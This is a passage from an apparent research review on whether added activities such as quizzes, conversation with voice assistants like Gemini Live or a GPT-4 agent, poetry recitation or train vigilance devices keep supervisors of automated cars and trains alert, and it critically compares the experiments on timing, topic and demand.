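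The experiment could not have shown any benefit from added activity. Each drive lasted only one to two minutes, with a five-minute break afterwards, so nobody had time to become underloaded. The drivers had also practised the emergencies and knew that one might come. Hwang and colleagues accept that spoken tasks might help people who have monitored for a long time or feel drowsy, and warn that a ban could remove this benefit.

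### Conversation and participation

Talking has a similar drawback on public roads. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) studied Gemini Live, Google's conversational voice assistant, in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*. Thirty-two people drove an ordinary car by hand around a town in Maryland. Every three to five seconds, a device on the driver's collarbone vibrated, and the driver had to press a switch on one finger.

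| Activity while driving | Vibrations missed |
|---|---|
| Following directions on the screen | 29% |
| Hands-free phone call | 43% |
| Extended conversation with Gemini Live | 43% |
| Single question to Gemini Live | 45% |
| Checking sums while remembering words | 52% |

Monk and colleagues, two of whom work for Google, conclude that Gemini Live is about as demanding as a hands-free call and that this supports its safe use on the road. Drivers looked away from the road only briefly, and they missed no more vibrations late in a conversation than early in it, at least over the first six minutes. Phone calls slow reactions in experiments but do not seem to raise crash risk in studies of everyday driving, so how reassuring the comparison is depends on which evidence one trusts.

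The drivers barely noticed the extra load of talking to Gemini Live. Their median rating for mental effort was 1 out of 5, the same as for following directions, but they missed 1.5 times as many vibrations when they talked. A researcher who relied on such ratings would put conversation and plain driving at the same point on the curve.

This experiment also provides little evidence about underload, because the drivers already had plenty to do. They were steering through a town, looking for turnings and responding to a device every few seconds. Missing a vibration also indicates that attention is elsewhere less directly than missing a hazard does.

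Papachristos, Merritt and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Strategies for Safe Driving*, measured arousal alongside driving errors. Their 21 drivers, none of them fatigued, made simulated motorway drives of about five minutes with either music or an adventure story. They only listened in some drives and took part in others, either by voice (singing along or choosing what happened next in the story) or physically (for example, by tapping the steering wheel). Two observers counted errors such as crossing a lane marking, speeding or following too closely.

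| How drivers took part | Skin conductance (microsiemens) | Driving errors |
|---|---|---|
| Listening only | 6.24 | 5.1 |
| By voice | 6.78 | 7.3 |
| Physically | 6.64 | 7.9 |

Joining in by voice raised drivers' skin conductance, which rises with arousal, by about 9% and raised their errors by 43%. Papachristos and colleagues argue that taking part by voice gives the best balance between arousal and driving performance, but this depends on how much a gain in arousal is worth. For drivers who are already alert, it is hard to see why more arousal would be worth more errors. Every drive in the experiment included music or a story, so the results cannot show whether listening alone helped or harmed.

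The results for music and stories are hard to fit to any curve based on arousal alone. Drivers had higher arousal with music than with stories (7.16 microsiemens against 5.94) but made fewer errors (5.8 against 7.7). When drivers joined in, however, both arousal and errors were higher. Following a plot and making choices probably takes more thought than hearing or singing a familiar song, regardless of the effect on arousal.

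### Graded tasks in very drowsy drivers

At the opposite extreme, *Effects of Adopting Voice Assistants Countermeasures on Alerting Drowsy Drivers Across Age* (Zhang, Carsten and colleagues, 2025) tested five levels of voice interaction on drivers who were already drowsy. The participants were 29 men aged 24 to 60 who drove late at night after 16 hours awake. Once a week for five weeks, each man manually followed a truck along a dark simulated motorway. The voice interaction began only after he rated himself at least 7 on the KSS and scored no more than 70% on a simple reaction test.

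For the next three and a half minutes, the driver heard either nothing or a voice reciting poetry. One poem was in French, which none of the drivers understood. The others were well-known Chinese poems, and the driver either listened, repeated each line, or answered with the next line from memory. The table gives sleepiness for the 15 younger drivers, aged 24 to 35, and lane variation for all the drivers, with silence set at 100.

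| Voice interaction | KSS afterwards (younger drivers) | Variation in lane position (all drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 8.0 | 100 |
| Listening to French | 7.6 | 102 |
| Listening to Chinese | 7.1 | 95 |
| Repeating lines | 6.1 | 75 |
| Answering with the next line | 4.8 | 78 |

Sleepiness fell with each increase in demand, but steering was steadiest when drivers repeated lines. Zhang and colleagues write that lane keeping was steadier with answering than with repeating, but their averages show the reverse. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. If a larger experiment confirmed it, steering would be steadiest at a lower demand than the one at which drivers feel most awake, and a designer who relied on sleepiness ratings would set the demand too high.

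The reaction test, in which drivers pressed a button when a square turned into a triangle, came closest to measuring detection. The middle-aged drivers scored about 65% after answering Chinese poems with the next line, 66% after only listening to them, and 43% after silence. The younger drivers' scores did not differ significantly. Listening was as good as speaking on this test, though it reduced sleepiness much less. Because the test came after the voice had stopped, it did not measure what drivers noticed while speaking.

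No task in this experiment was hard enough to show at what difficulty the benefits would end. Supplying the next line of a familiar poem takes some memory, but far less than a 2-back task. The drivers also had no hazard to respond to, and Zhang and colleagues measured only the immediate effect.

The workload ratings pose a deeper problem for the equation because they suggest that demands do not simply add up. Drivers rated driving while repeating lines as less work than driving in silence, with average NASA-TLX scores of 37 and 45. Drivers who talked to Vid also gave lower workload ratings, perhaps because they needed less effort to stay awake. If demand were measured by such ratings, A would be negative for these tasks, and the equation would place a drowsy driver who starts talking further from the ideal.

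### Whether anyone has found both sides

Tasks that take some thought harmed alert drivers and helped very drowsy ones, which fits an inverted U. But the difference might instead come from what the researchers measured. Hwang and colleagues measured responses to hazards, while Zhang and colleagues mostly measured sleepiness and steering. Earlier experiments had found that talking can steady steering without speeding up detection, and even while impairing it.

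The most promising evidence is a 2020 experiment by Ma and colleagues, which Ansar and Farooq (2024) describe briefly in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*. Drivers played Tetris at five levels of workload, and their takeover performance was best at a moderate level and worse at both extremes. Five levels are enough to test the shape of the curve relating workload to performance. Because everyone played the same game, differences in how interesting the tasks were are also less likely to explain the result than in Oron-Gilad and colleagues' comparison of three different tasks.

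However, Ansar and Farooq discuss this result in the context of takeovers that the car requests, so the drivers probably did not have to notice the problem unaided. Tetris also occupies the eyes and hands, so the best level for someone waiting for an alarm could be far too much for a Level 2 driver, who has to keep watching the road.

Researchers can also look for the peak by adding the same activity to a light workload and a heavy one. NC State's *how simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) reports that questions about the drive improved monitoring and takeovers when people chose their own side activities, but not when they were solving demanding anagrams for money. This fits the equation, since people solving anagrams should have little or no shortfall. But they may just have been too busy to attend to the questions.

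None of these studies shows both sides of the curve for silent failures, which is the case that matters most for Level 2 drivers.

### When the peak comes after the results

A researcher who decides where the peak is after seeing the results can fit the model to any comparison between one activity and none. If the quiz helped, the researcher can conclude that the drivers were well below the ideal demand, and if it did harm, that they were near the ideal or above it. In the equation, the quiz helps when D is greater than M + A/2 and harms when D is smaller.

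With three or more levels of demand, the model rules out worse performance at a middle level than at both extremes, wherever the peak lies. Hwang and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with 86% of drivers avoiding a collision with no task, 68% with a moderate task and 72% with the hardest. But the difference between the moderate and hardest tasks amounts to two drivers, so it does not refute the model.

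A much larger recovery might not refute the curve either. If drivers put less effort into the 2-back task, its actual demand during the drive was lower than its rating of 57, and a defender of the curve could choose whatever lower value fits. Hwang and colleagues did check their explanation against the drivers' accuracy, but nobody knows how to convert a ten-point drop in accuracy into units of demand. If defenders can adjust both the curve's peak and each task's demand after seeing the results, no result can contradict the model.

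The claim that performance peaks at a moderate workload can be refuted if the peak is fixed in advance. The workload scale that Kusch and Frank used on the test track sets the ideal at 100, and a symmetrical curve around that point does not fit their results. Drivers with and without the tablet task were about equally far from the ideal, yet those with the tablet did much worse in silent failures. A defender of the curve could reply that performance falls more steeply above the ideal than below it, or that the ideal is not 100. Either reply is reasonable if it leads to a new prediction that someone then tests.

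A better test would repeat the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, but with the failure coming after five minutes for some drivers and after fifty dull minutes for others, at each of several levels of spoken demand. The researchers would estimate the ideal demand from half of the drivers and use it to predict the results of the other half. If the inverted U is right, the best level of activity should be higher after fifty minutes than after five, and the hardest tasks should still worsen performance. If performance fell with every increase in demand even after fifty minutes, that would favour resource theory and seriously weaken the case for added activity at Level 2.

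## What the activity should be about, and when it should come

Besides deciding how demanding an added activity should be, a designer has to choose its subject and timing. For example, a voice assistant in a car could ask the driver about the road or about something else, and it could start at once or wait until the driver grows drowsy. Researchers disagree about both choices, and only a few experiments have compared the options directly.

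### Questions about the road or about something else

The argument for road questions is that a supervisor needs to watch the road as well as stay awake. Someone absorbed in a quiz can miss the car drifting out of its lane, but having to report the speed limit makes them look outside for a sign, and they may then notice the drift. Unrelated talk can also take attention off the scene. Atchley and colleagues used a word-association task unrelated to the road, and students who did it throughout a drive remembered about half as many billboards as those who drove in silence.

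Tasks about the supervised scene have had some success. Mishler and Chen cite a 2012 air traffic control experiment in which the extra task of clicking on each aircraft as it entered the airspace eliminated the vigilance decrement. *Small Talk, Big Impact* summarizes a 2019 simulator experiment in which Bier and colleagues asked drivers trivia questions linked to the drive. The trivia delayed fatigue, but so did having a co-driver, so the benefit may not have come from the link to the drive.

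The argument for asking questions unrelated to the road comes from multiple-resource theory, which implies that talking should interfere little with watching. A question about the road loses this advantage because it makes the driver look for one thing when a hazard could appear anywhere. There is also the least to ask about on the dullest roads.

Mishler and Chen compared the two kinds of question directly. If supervisors are underloaded, both should help, and road questions should help more because they are more engaging. If monitoring exhausts supervisors, both should do harm, and road questions should do more harm because they use the eyes.

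The 117 participants, mostly students, believed they were helping to train an automated vehicle. For 45 minutes, they watched a desktop monitor showing a video of a drive, in which a car passed in the oncoming lane every two seconds. Of the 1,350 cars, 68 crossed the centre line, and participants had five seconds to press the space bar each time. One group also heard eight recorded general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Another heard eight questions about things beside the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles an hour. The questions came at irregular intervals, and participants only had to say yes or no. A third group heard no questions.

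| Measure (average) | General questions | Road questions | No questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards reported | 97.97% | 94.54% | 94.53% |
| Hazards missed, out of 68 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Sensitivity (A′) | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.978 |

Contrary to both predictions, general questions helped and road questions made no difference. The benefit appeared mainly in the second half of the session, when a remedy for the vigilance decrement should help. Among people who heard general questions, detection fell between the first and second quarters and then held steady, but in the other groups it fell again in the third quarter. People who heard general questions also remained more willing to report a hazard.

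The questions evidently kept people from missing some hazards but did not make them quicker to report the ones they saw. Across all three groups, the average response time rose from 1.03 seconds in the first quarter to 1.11 in the last, with no significant difference between groups. Workload ratings were lowest with general questions, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Why the road questions did not help

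Mishler and Chen attribute the result to competition for visual attention. In their view, a question of either kind re-engages a bored driver, perhaps by interrupting unrelated thoughts and providing a short break. But a road question also takes up some of the visual attention needed for monitoring, which cancels the benefit. This would explain why neither theory alone predicted the result.

This account is plausible, but it requires the harm and the benefit to be almost exactly equal, since detection rates with road questions and with no questions differed by only 0.01 percentage points. It also requires any visual harm to have lasted beyond the question, because no question coincided with a hazard, so nobody missed an oncoming car because they were looking for a speed limit sign at that moment.

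This may have happened because participants kept watching for the next thing they might be asked about. The road questions were all about things on the right side of the road, but the hazards came from the oncoming lane on the left, so participants who had learned where the answers were might have kept glancing away from the hazards. If so, the experiment shows only that questions should not draw attention to the wrong place, not that they should avoid the road altogether. A fairer test would add a group that answers questions about the oncoming traffic and would track where everyone looks.

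The same spacing of questions and hazards limits how far the favourable result applies. Because the hazards came only between questions, the result doesn't show how many a driver would miss while listening to a question and answering it. On a real road, the automation could fail at those times too.

The hazards also came far more often than real failures do, about every 35 seconds during the 40 minutes when they could occur, so participants always had reason to expect another. A supervisor who has seen no failure for weeks is likely to be much less prepared, and may need more than an occasional easy question. Mishler and Chen also acknowledge that they used only one kind of hazard, that participants could not take control of the car, and that false alarms were too rare for the signal detection results to be reliable.

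### Saving the activity until it is needed

A quiz does little for a driver who is still alert and may distract them, which suggests waiting until the driver becomes drowsy. Paul Atchley, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, and Mark Chan, then a doctoral student there, tested this idea in simulator experiments. Their participants all steered the car themselves, so the results apply only indirectly to supervisors.

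The series began unpromisingly with Chan and Atchley's 2009 paper, *Effects of Cell Phone Conversations on Driver Performance*. Thirty students drove along a dull highway for about 25 minutes. One group heard a word every four seconds throughout the drive and replied with the first word that came to mind. Another group did this only in the last fifth of the drive, and a third drove in silence.

Near the end of the drive, shortly before a gust of wind, the students who had just begun talking held a steadier course than those who had been talking all along. But they drove closer to the line between the lanes and apparently strayed partly into the next lane. Twice during the drive, a parked car pulled out when the student was one second away, and the groups did not differ significantly in avoiding it. With ten students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.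 Chan and Atchley concluded that the benefits of talking did not outweigh its costs.

Two years later, in *Potential benefits and costs of concurrent task engagement to maintain vigilance*, Atchley and Chan compared the same three schedules on another short, monotonous drive and reached a more favourable conclusion. Talking improved lane keeping and steering when vigilance was lowest. They suggested that a system monitoring the driver's performance could start a task when the driver needed one.

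Longer drives gave fatigue more time to develop. In the story-retelling experiment by Chan and Atchley, each student made one long drive under each schedule. In 2014, Atchley and colleagues used word association again, this time recording EEG from four groups of ten students. The fourth group listened to episodes of the radio programme *This American Life* for the whole 90 minutes.

In both experiments, everyone who talked had breaks. The stories came in bouts, and students who did word association throughout the drive talked for the first ten minutes and then for two minutes in every ten, although the paper calls this schedule "continuous". The table shows how much the car wandered from side to side in the last ten minutes, with the story results converted to metres.

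| Schedule | Retelling stories | Word association |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 0.46 m | 0.55 m |
| Repeated throughout the drive | 0.42 m | 0.49 m |
| Last ten minutes only | 0.41 m | 0.38 m |
| Radio throughout the drive | – | 0.46 m |

In both experiments, drivers who began talking late steered more steadily than drivers with no task. In the word-association experiment, they also did significantly better than drivers who had talked at intervals throughout. In the story experiment, the two schedules gave almost the same result, and Chan and Atchley accepted that this called the value of a specially timed task into question.

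The EEG results favour the late task, but less clearly than the steering does. Atchley and colleagues used the index

(alpha + theta) / beta,

which falls as people become more alert. When the late group began to talk, its average fell from 4.25 to 3.24, and no other group changed significantly. But a comparison between groups in the last ten minutes showed the late talkers to be significantly more alert only than the radio listeners, not than the silent drivers. Movement and equipment failures had also forced the researchers to discard the data of 29 of the original 69 students.

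Atchley and colleagues give another reason to think that talking woke the drivers up. In a separate analysis of some of the same students, they found that small steering corrections became more common as the drive went on, and that both talking late in the drive and suddenly having to brake reduced them. Sudden braking presumably rouses a tired driver, so talking may do the same. But Li and colleagues found that small corrections became more frequent under mental load, so their number is an uncertain sign of alertness.

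### Why a late task might work better

Atchley and colleagues suggest that a task loses its novelty with repetition and then only interferes with attention. A driver who has been producing word associations for over an hour may do it as mechanically as steering and get no stimulation from it. Another explanation, from resource theory, is that the earlier talking has used up capacity the driver needs at the end.

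The inverted U explains only part of the pattern. It predicts that an early task will do little good, because the driver is still alert. But it doesn't explain why a task at the end of the drive should help a drowsy driver less if they have done it before. Explaining that requires an effect of past activity, such as boredom with the task or depletion.

A simpler explanation is that the advantage of the late schedule may reflect how much people were talking when the researchers measured their steering. In the word-association experiment, the late group apparently talked for all of the last ten minutes, while the group that had talked all along did so for only two of them. In the story experiment, both groups retold four stories in the last ten minutes and steered about equally well. Giving both groups the same amount of word association at the end would test this explanation.

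The billboard results cannot establish that late talking is safe. Late talkers recalled as many billboards as silent drivers, but they had passed most of the billboards before they started talking. Their recall shows that they paid attention during the silent part of the drive, but it is almost no evidence of how much they noticed while talking.

Introducing the activity late is harder with a supervisor than with students in an experiment with a fixed end, because somebody or something has to decide when the supervisor has become drowsy. Atchley and Chan's proposal relies on driving performance, which can't be measured when the person isn't steering. A camera that tracks the eyes could be used instead, but it would have to respond to early signs of drowsiness, because by the time the eyes are closing, the supervisor may already have missed a silent failure.

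### A language-model agent on a test track

*Small Talk, Big Impact*, which Lewis Cockram and colleagues presented in 2026, describes a 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues put a language-model agent in a driving simulator. Frequent and infrequent conversations both raised drivers' arousal on the EEG compared with no conversation. Cockram's team moved the test to a real Level 3 car on a closed track in Australia. Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring systems, helped fund their work.

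The agent, called Zoe, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and spoke through open-ear headphones, so the driver could still hear the car. Its instructions combined the two strategies that Mishler and Chen had kept separate. Zoe mostly asked about the surroundings, for example whether the driver had seen any wildlife, but it could also offer brief challenges and facts. It was instructed to keep its requests short, remind drivers that the road came first, and stop if it became a distraction.

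Forty people took part during the day, each with a safety driver beside them. For the first half-hour, they watched short documentaries while the car drove itself, and took over three times when asked. The safety driver then switched off the videos, and the car began seven identical three-minute laps at up to 50 km/h while the participants had nothing to do. At the start of the sixth lap, Zoe started a two-minute conversation with 25 of them. The other 15 continued in silence.

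Participants rated their sleepiness aloud on the KSS before the drive and at the start of the fifth and seventh laps. The average for all 40 rose from 3.15 before the drive to 4.29 on the fifth lap, with no significant difference between the groups. By the seventh lap, ratings had fallen significantly among participants who had talked to Zoe but had continued to rise in the silent group, and the two groups differed significantly for the first time.

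These drivers were not very sleepy to begin with, since a rating of 4.29 is on the alert side of the scale's midpoint. The experiment therefore shows that a short conversation can perk up mildly bored people in the daytime. The late-night experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant to drivers who are struggling to stay awake, although its participants steered the car and heard poetry.

Expectation may also have influenced the ratings, because an introductory video had told everyone that the study concerned a conversational agent that might speak to them during the drive. The study compared Zoe only with silence, so a few words from the safety driver might have worked just as well. The video recordings give some support that doesn't depend on ratings, since drivers who talked to Zoe fidgeted less and looked around more, while the silent group showed no similar change. Some of the drivers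 who talked to Zoe still yawned and blinked slowly afterwards.

### What drivers thought of the conversation

In interviews, nearly everyone agreed that the agent, Zoe, could wake a driver up, but they disagreed about whether they would want it. One participant said Zoe made them more alert but was "really boring", and another doubted that anyone could keep up a superficial conversation with a robot for long. A third would have preferred to discuss American politics and complained that Zoe kept returning to what was outside the car. Others thought an agent should talk only about the road, the speed or the weather.

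Cockram and colleagues sort these preferences into three types: wanting only safety prompts, wanting entertainment and wanting company. They warn that people would switch off an agent that kept talking about things that did not interest them. This is an argument for unrelated topics, but Mishler and Chen's experiment could not address it because participants answered only eight questions and could not turn the voice off. The drawback, as Wang and colleagues found, is that drivers can become more absorbed in activities they choose themselves.

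Complaints about distraction came more often from people who had not grown sleepier during the laps. Some of them distrusted the automation and were already watching it closely. This fits the case for late timing, since an alert driver gains little from being interrupted. Cockram and colleagues therefore suggest using a driver-monitoring system to determine when the agent speaks.

The two clearest complaints the paper quotes came from people in the silent group, who tried Zoe only after the drive and so were imagining how it might distract a driver. Even so, one of them identified the same problem as Mishler and Chen, saying that a driver asked to describe the surroundings might look away from the road. Drivers who talked to Zoe during the drive may also have underestimated its demands, as drivers did with Gemini Live.

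One participant touched the steering wheel when Zoe first spoke, then relaxed when they realized it was not a takeover request. A driver who learns to expect conversation from the voice could make the opposite mistake and respond slowly when it announces an emergency. Giving the takeover request a distinct sound would reduce the risk of both mistakes.

On the last lap, a few minutes after the conversation, the car prompted the driver to take over for an emergency lane change. Takeovers were outside the paper's scope, and it does not analyse how the two groups performed. The paper is therefore evidence that talking to a language model can make people feel less sleepy in a real automated car, but not that it helps them take over better.

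### How long the benefit lasts

The right schedule depends on how long the benefit lasts after the activity ends. If the benefit stops at once, as it did with trivia games in manual driving, the activity has to run for most of the watch. If it lasts twenty minutes, an occasional conversation could be enough. Cockram and colleagues took their final sleepiness rating about a minute after Zoe stopped talking, and they leave open how soon drivers would have become tired again.

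The best sign of a lasting benefit comes from Mishler and Chen. No question coincided with a hazard, so people who heard general questions must have gained their advantage in the gaps between questions, which averaged more than five minutes. But the published results do not separate hazards that came soon after a question from those that came several minutes later, so it is unclear how quickly the effect faded.

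Distraction can also continue after an activity ends. Work Truck, a trade publication, describes research for the American motoring organization AAA on drivers using voice systems. Drivers could remain distracted, to a potentially unsafe degree, for up to 27 seconds after finishing a task with the worst systems and for more than 15 seconds with the least distracting ones. A supervisor who has just finished a conversation may therefore still be slow to notice a silent failure.

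A simple calculation shows how these durations affect the schedule. Let d be the length of the activity, b the time its benefit lasts afterwards, and r the time the distraction lasts afterwards. If a new activity begins each time the benefit runs out, and the distraction ends before the benefit does, then

share of time distracted = (d + r) / (d + b).

The table uses 27 seconds for r, the worst case in the AAA research. The values of b are illustrative because nobody has measured b.

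| Benefit lasts for | Ten-second question | Two-minute conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 53% | 82% |
| 10 minutes | 6% | 20% |
| 20 minutes | 3% | 11% |

If the benefit lasted only a minute, even short questions would leave the supervisor distracted for more than half the time. If it lasted ten minutes or more, the distraction might be acceptable, especially since a simple yes or no question probably distracts people for less than 27 seconds. One of the drivers who talked to Zoe suggested two or three minutes of conversation every twenty minutes, which would be reasonable if the benefit lasted until the next conversation.

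The calculation also assumes that every conversation works as well as the one before. Atchley and colleagues suspect that a late task works because it is novel. If so, the benefit will shrink with repetition, and the conversations will have to come closer together. Cockram and colleagues tested each driver in a single session, so they could not tell whether Zoe would still wake people up after a month of commuting. A better experiment would stage silent failures one, five, ten and twenty minutes after a conversation, and bring the same drivers back over several weeks.

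## Evidence from train driving

Many train drivers have to respond to a safety device throughout every shift. Railways therefore have long experience with one kind of added activity, performed by people who are used to it.

### How trains differ from cars

A train driver cannot steer around an obstacle and needs a long distance to stop. Marinakos (1997), in *Effects of Control Automation on Operator Attention and Risk Probability*, a thesis on high-speed trains, adds that the driver's view is often short compared with the distance the train covers. A car driver who brakes when something suddenly looms ahead may still avoid a crash, but a train driver who brakes that late often cannot stop in time. An activity that makes people slower to notice distant hazards could therefore do more harm on a train than in a car.

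Signalling systems correct some of the driver's mistakes. Robinson, Waters and colleagues (2015), in *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers*, describe how the European system, ERTMS, alerts a driver who has not responded when required and intervenes if the driver still does nothing. But in their simulator test, the signals cleared the train to cross a road whose barriers were still up. No alarm sounded, so for the driver this was much like a silent failure.

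Train drivers are also professionals who work shifts, and employers select them partly for their ability to stay attentive. However, drivers often know their route very well, which may make a quiet journey even less demanding. Cabs have several audible alarms, and a radio or a conversation could compete with them.

### Whether supervising a train causes underload

The clearest evidence that automation slows train drivers' reactions comes from an experiment that Spring, McIntosh and colleagues presented in 2009 and published in *Level of automation* (2012). Forty students drove a simple computer simulation of an intercity passenger train, each with one of four levels of automation. A signal failed once in the first ten minutes and once after an hour. The researchers measured how far the train was from the failure when each student began emergency braking.

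| Level of automation | What the student had | Vigilance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Manual control | Baseline |
| Low | Manual control with signals shown in the cab | Tended to be better |
| Intermediate | The same, with automatic intervention at excessive speed | About the same |
| High | Autopilot | Worst of the four |

Students supervising the autopilot were also the only group that braked later after an hour than at the start, but this was only a trend. The experiment is therefore better evidence that supervising a train delays braking than that the delay grows with monotony. The participants were also students rather than train drivers, and each group probably had only about ten.

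Marinakos had found the opposite in a more elaborate simulator of a high-speed train. The thesis compared manual driving, a cruise control that held the speed the driver chose, and an autopilot, and kept emergencies very rare. People supervising the autopilot detected emergencies best, and their performance declined least over time, although reacting to an obstruction put them under more stress. Perhaps controlling a fast train by hand takes so much attention that people can watch for problems better when an autopilot does it.

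In a two-hour simulator study by Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017), *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*, 26 professional drivers grew more fatigued over time by both their own ratings and physiological measures, but automation made no detectable difference. Driving a train by hand may already be so monotonous that automating the speed control adds little fatigue. *From GoA2 to Remote Operation*, by Naumann and Brandenburger, reports that other experiments by the same group did find unfavourable effects on workload, fatigue and performance under GoA2, the grade at which the driver only monitors. The review *Mental workload assessment and prediction for train operators* also describes diverse findings on how automation and other cab systems affect workload.

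For the 2011 doctoral thesis *Monotony*, Dunn surveyed drivers of ordinary trains and found that they regularly experienced monotony and fatigue at work, particularly those on passenger trains. Most believed that this made them worse at handling the train.

The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a study for the EU research programme Europe's Rail, links boredom under GoA2 to incidents including one at Notting Hill Gate on the London Underground in 2018 and a derailment on the Bucharest Metro in 2019. It also attributes the derailment to software limitations and too much trust in the automation, so the derailment is weak evidence about boredom. The report predicts more underload on a Swedish line as drivers become supervisors, but this prediction is based on comparing lists of tasks, not on measuring drivers at work.

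### When responding becomes automatic

Evidence that train drivers are underloaded does not show that an extra task would help them. The task with the longest record on railways is responding to a vigilance device. On German trains, the SIFA device requires the driver to respond regularly. If the driver does not, it sounds a warning and eventually applies the emergency brake.

Peter and colleagues concluded in 1983 that a paced task of this kind was an inefficient check on vigilance. A German laboratory experiment from 1990 helps explain why. Researchers recorded the EEG of twelve train drivers, who were used to SIFA, and twelve truck drivers, who were not, while they operated the device in extremely monotonous conditions. Nine of the train drivers fell into light sleep at least once, compared with four of the truck drivers. Even so, the train drivers operated the device better and triggered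 fewer warnings relative to how often they slept. The truck drivers made three errors serious enough to have stopped a real train.

After years of practice, repeating the same movement at the same pace takes little thought. A drowsy driver can apparently keep doing it out of habit, so the response does not show that the driver is watching the track. The two groups had different jobs as well as different experience of the device, so practice may not explain the whole difference between them. Even without the comparison, the basic problem remains that people who were falling asleep could still respond to the device as required.

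Responding may nevertheless rouse a driver for a moment. Drivers' heart rates tended to rise when operating SIFA interrupted light sleep. Experienced drivers may have learned to wake themselves briefly and rhythmically, which would keep the device from sounding without keeping them alert in between. Even if the device does not keep drivers attentive, it can still stop a train whose driver has collapsed.

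Automatic responding can also occur in a task that is meant to require attention. Basacik's *Detecting cognitive underload in train driving* describes a 2015 study in which 15 train drivers did a long version of the Sustained Attention to Response Task. People press a button for nearly every item but must hold back when a rare target appears. The drivers tended to respond faster and have a lower heart rate just before they made an error. A quick response can therefore be a sign that someone has stopped thinking about the task. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, performance did not get worse over time.

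### Making the response require thought

If the trouble with vigilance devices is that the response never changes, a prompt that needs a different answer each time might work better. Spring, Mcintosh and Baysari (2009), in *Counteracting the negative effects of high levels of train automation*, designed an experiment to test this. People supervising an autopilot would respond to 60 prompts in a 70-minute journey. With one device, they would press a single button whenever they heard a tone, much as drivers do on existing trains. With the other, they would answer a maths quiz about upcoming speed signs and signals by choosing one of nine buttons.

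The researchers predicted that responding to the prompts would improve vigilance. They also planned a separate experiment on how extra demands affect the workload of someone supervising the autopilot. They do not appear to have published results from either experiment, so their work supports the claim that autopilots cause a problem but not that responding to prompts solves it.

The closest published result is in *Driving monotonous routes in a train simulator* (Dunn and Williamson, 2012). Participants drove one of two equally monotonous routes, which differed only in how much thought the driving required. The small extra demand, which apparently involved working out the speed limit from a sum on each sign, protected performance for more than two hours. This is encouraging for Spring's quiz, but the participants were driving the train rather than supervising it, and the sums were part of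 the driving because participants needed them to know how fast to go.

The benefit may also be hard to reproduce. In a later experiment, 60 people drove a simulated car for two hours, some with ordinary speed signs and some with signs that required a calculation. The calculations gave no protection. This makes the train result a weak basis for a safety device but does not overturn it, since cars and trains differ in many ways.

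### Asking train drivers questions

Robinson and colleagues ran the most direct test of added activity in train driving. Nine experienced drivers completed two simulated journeys of about two hours each, on different days. They controlled the speed themselves, but the whole route had a 30 mph limit and they made no station stops. On one journey, an experimenter asked 45 short questions over the intercom, about one every two minutes. The questions were about the instruments, the track and possible emergencies, and drivers could ignore any that came at a bad moment.

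| Measure (average) | No questions | Questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness by the end (KSS) | 5.5 | 4.3 | No |
| Self-rated arousal | 1.7 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 45.6 | 57.1 | Yes |

The questions made drivers feel more active, but they did not improve their driving or their detection of hazards. Drivers were supposed to sound the horn when they saw track workers. They noticed two of the three groups of workers on every journey, and two drivers missed the remaining group whether or not they were answering questions. On both journeys they also overlooked many cases in which a routine warning tone failed to sound. Everyone noticed the open level crossing, which appeared only on a driver's second journey, and the questions did not significantly affect how quickly they reacted.

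Robinson and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have been motivated enough to avoid underload on both journeys. Most were unfamiliar with both the simulator and the route, which could also have kept them alert. In either case, the questions could have done little to help. The simulator was built for training, and its image was so coarse that reaction times may have depended partly on eyesight. With only nine drivers, the test could have detected only a large effect.

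There is also reason to doubt the improvement in how drivers felt. Before the drivers set off, the researchers explained how workload affects performance and showed them a diagram of the inverted U. The researchers wanted to reassure them that the questions were not meant to distract them, but the briefing may have led drivers to expect to feel better when they had more to do.

Most of the drivers liked the questions and thought they relieved boredom, but they said they would not want them on a real train and doubted that their colleagues would accept them. Music annoyed the person who tried it in a pilot session. The team had also considered briefing drivers on low workload and asking them to rate their workload regularly and describe aloud what they were doing and seeing, but worried that this would amount to telling them to try harder.

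### Changing the driver's job

Because railways employ their drivers, they can redesign the work instead of adding a quiz to it, but it can be difficult to know what the remaining job consists of. *Identifying the characteristics of driving a GoA2.5 train* (Akatsuka, 2022) examines a Japanese plan for rural lines with level crossings. The train would drive itself while a crew member in the front cab, not necessarily a licensed driver, watched the track and stopped the train in an emergency. Of 37 driving tasks, 15 would pass to the automation. In normal running, the crew member would do little by hand except press a button to set off.

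Akatsuka distinguishes waiting for something to go wrong from actively looking for possible problems. For example, a crew member who sees a car approaching a crossing has to consider that it may not stop. The Japanese job would still require this active search, but without the planning, acting and checking that help keep a driver's mind busy. If Akatsuka is right, a useful added activity would encourage people to search for hazards. Describing the track aloud might do this. Akatsuka did not test any remedy or observe any crews. The paper ends with a draft ten-item questionnaire for measuring monotony over a whole shift.

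Dressler and colleagues propose better training and interface design, and discuss limiting how long drivers use the automation at a stretch. A Dutch railway company raised the idea of such limits after a simulator study suggested that drivers could lose track of what the train was doing. Driving by hand at set intervals would resemble scheduled manual driving in cars. It might also preserve drivers' speed control and route knowledge, which can fade with disuse. But Dressler and colleagues say researchers still need to establish which parts of a journey the limits should apply to.

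They also mention a possible "mitigation tool" against boredom for drivers who use GoA2 for more than ten minutes, but don't say what it would do. Their report gives no evidence that ten minutes is the right threshold or that any added activity works.

Changing one job can also create work in another. Dressler and colleagues ran a Dutch simulation with a train driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller. The controllers' workload rose because information from the automated trains did not fit their existing systems and procedures. Automation can also make the driver's own job worse. Young warns, in a paper for ERA, the EU railway agency, that clumsy automation can leave people with an incoherent set of leftover tasks, which may increase their workload instead of reducing it.

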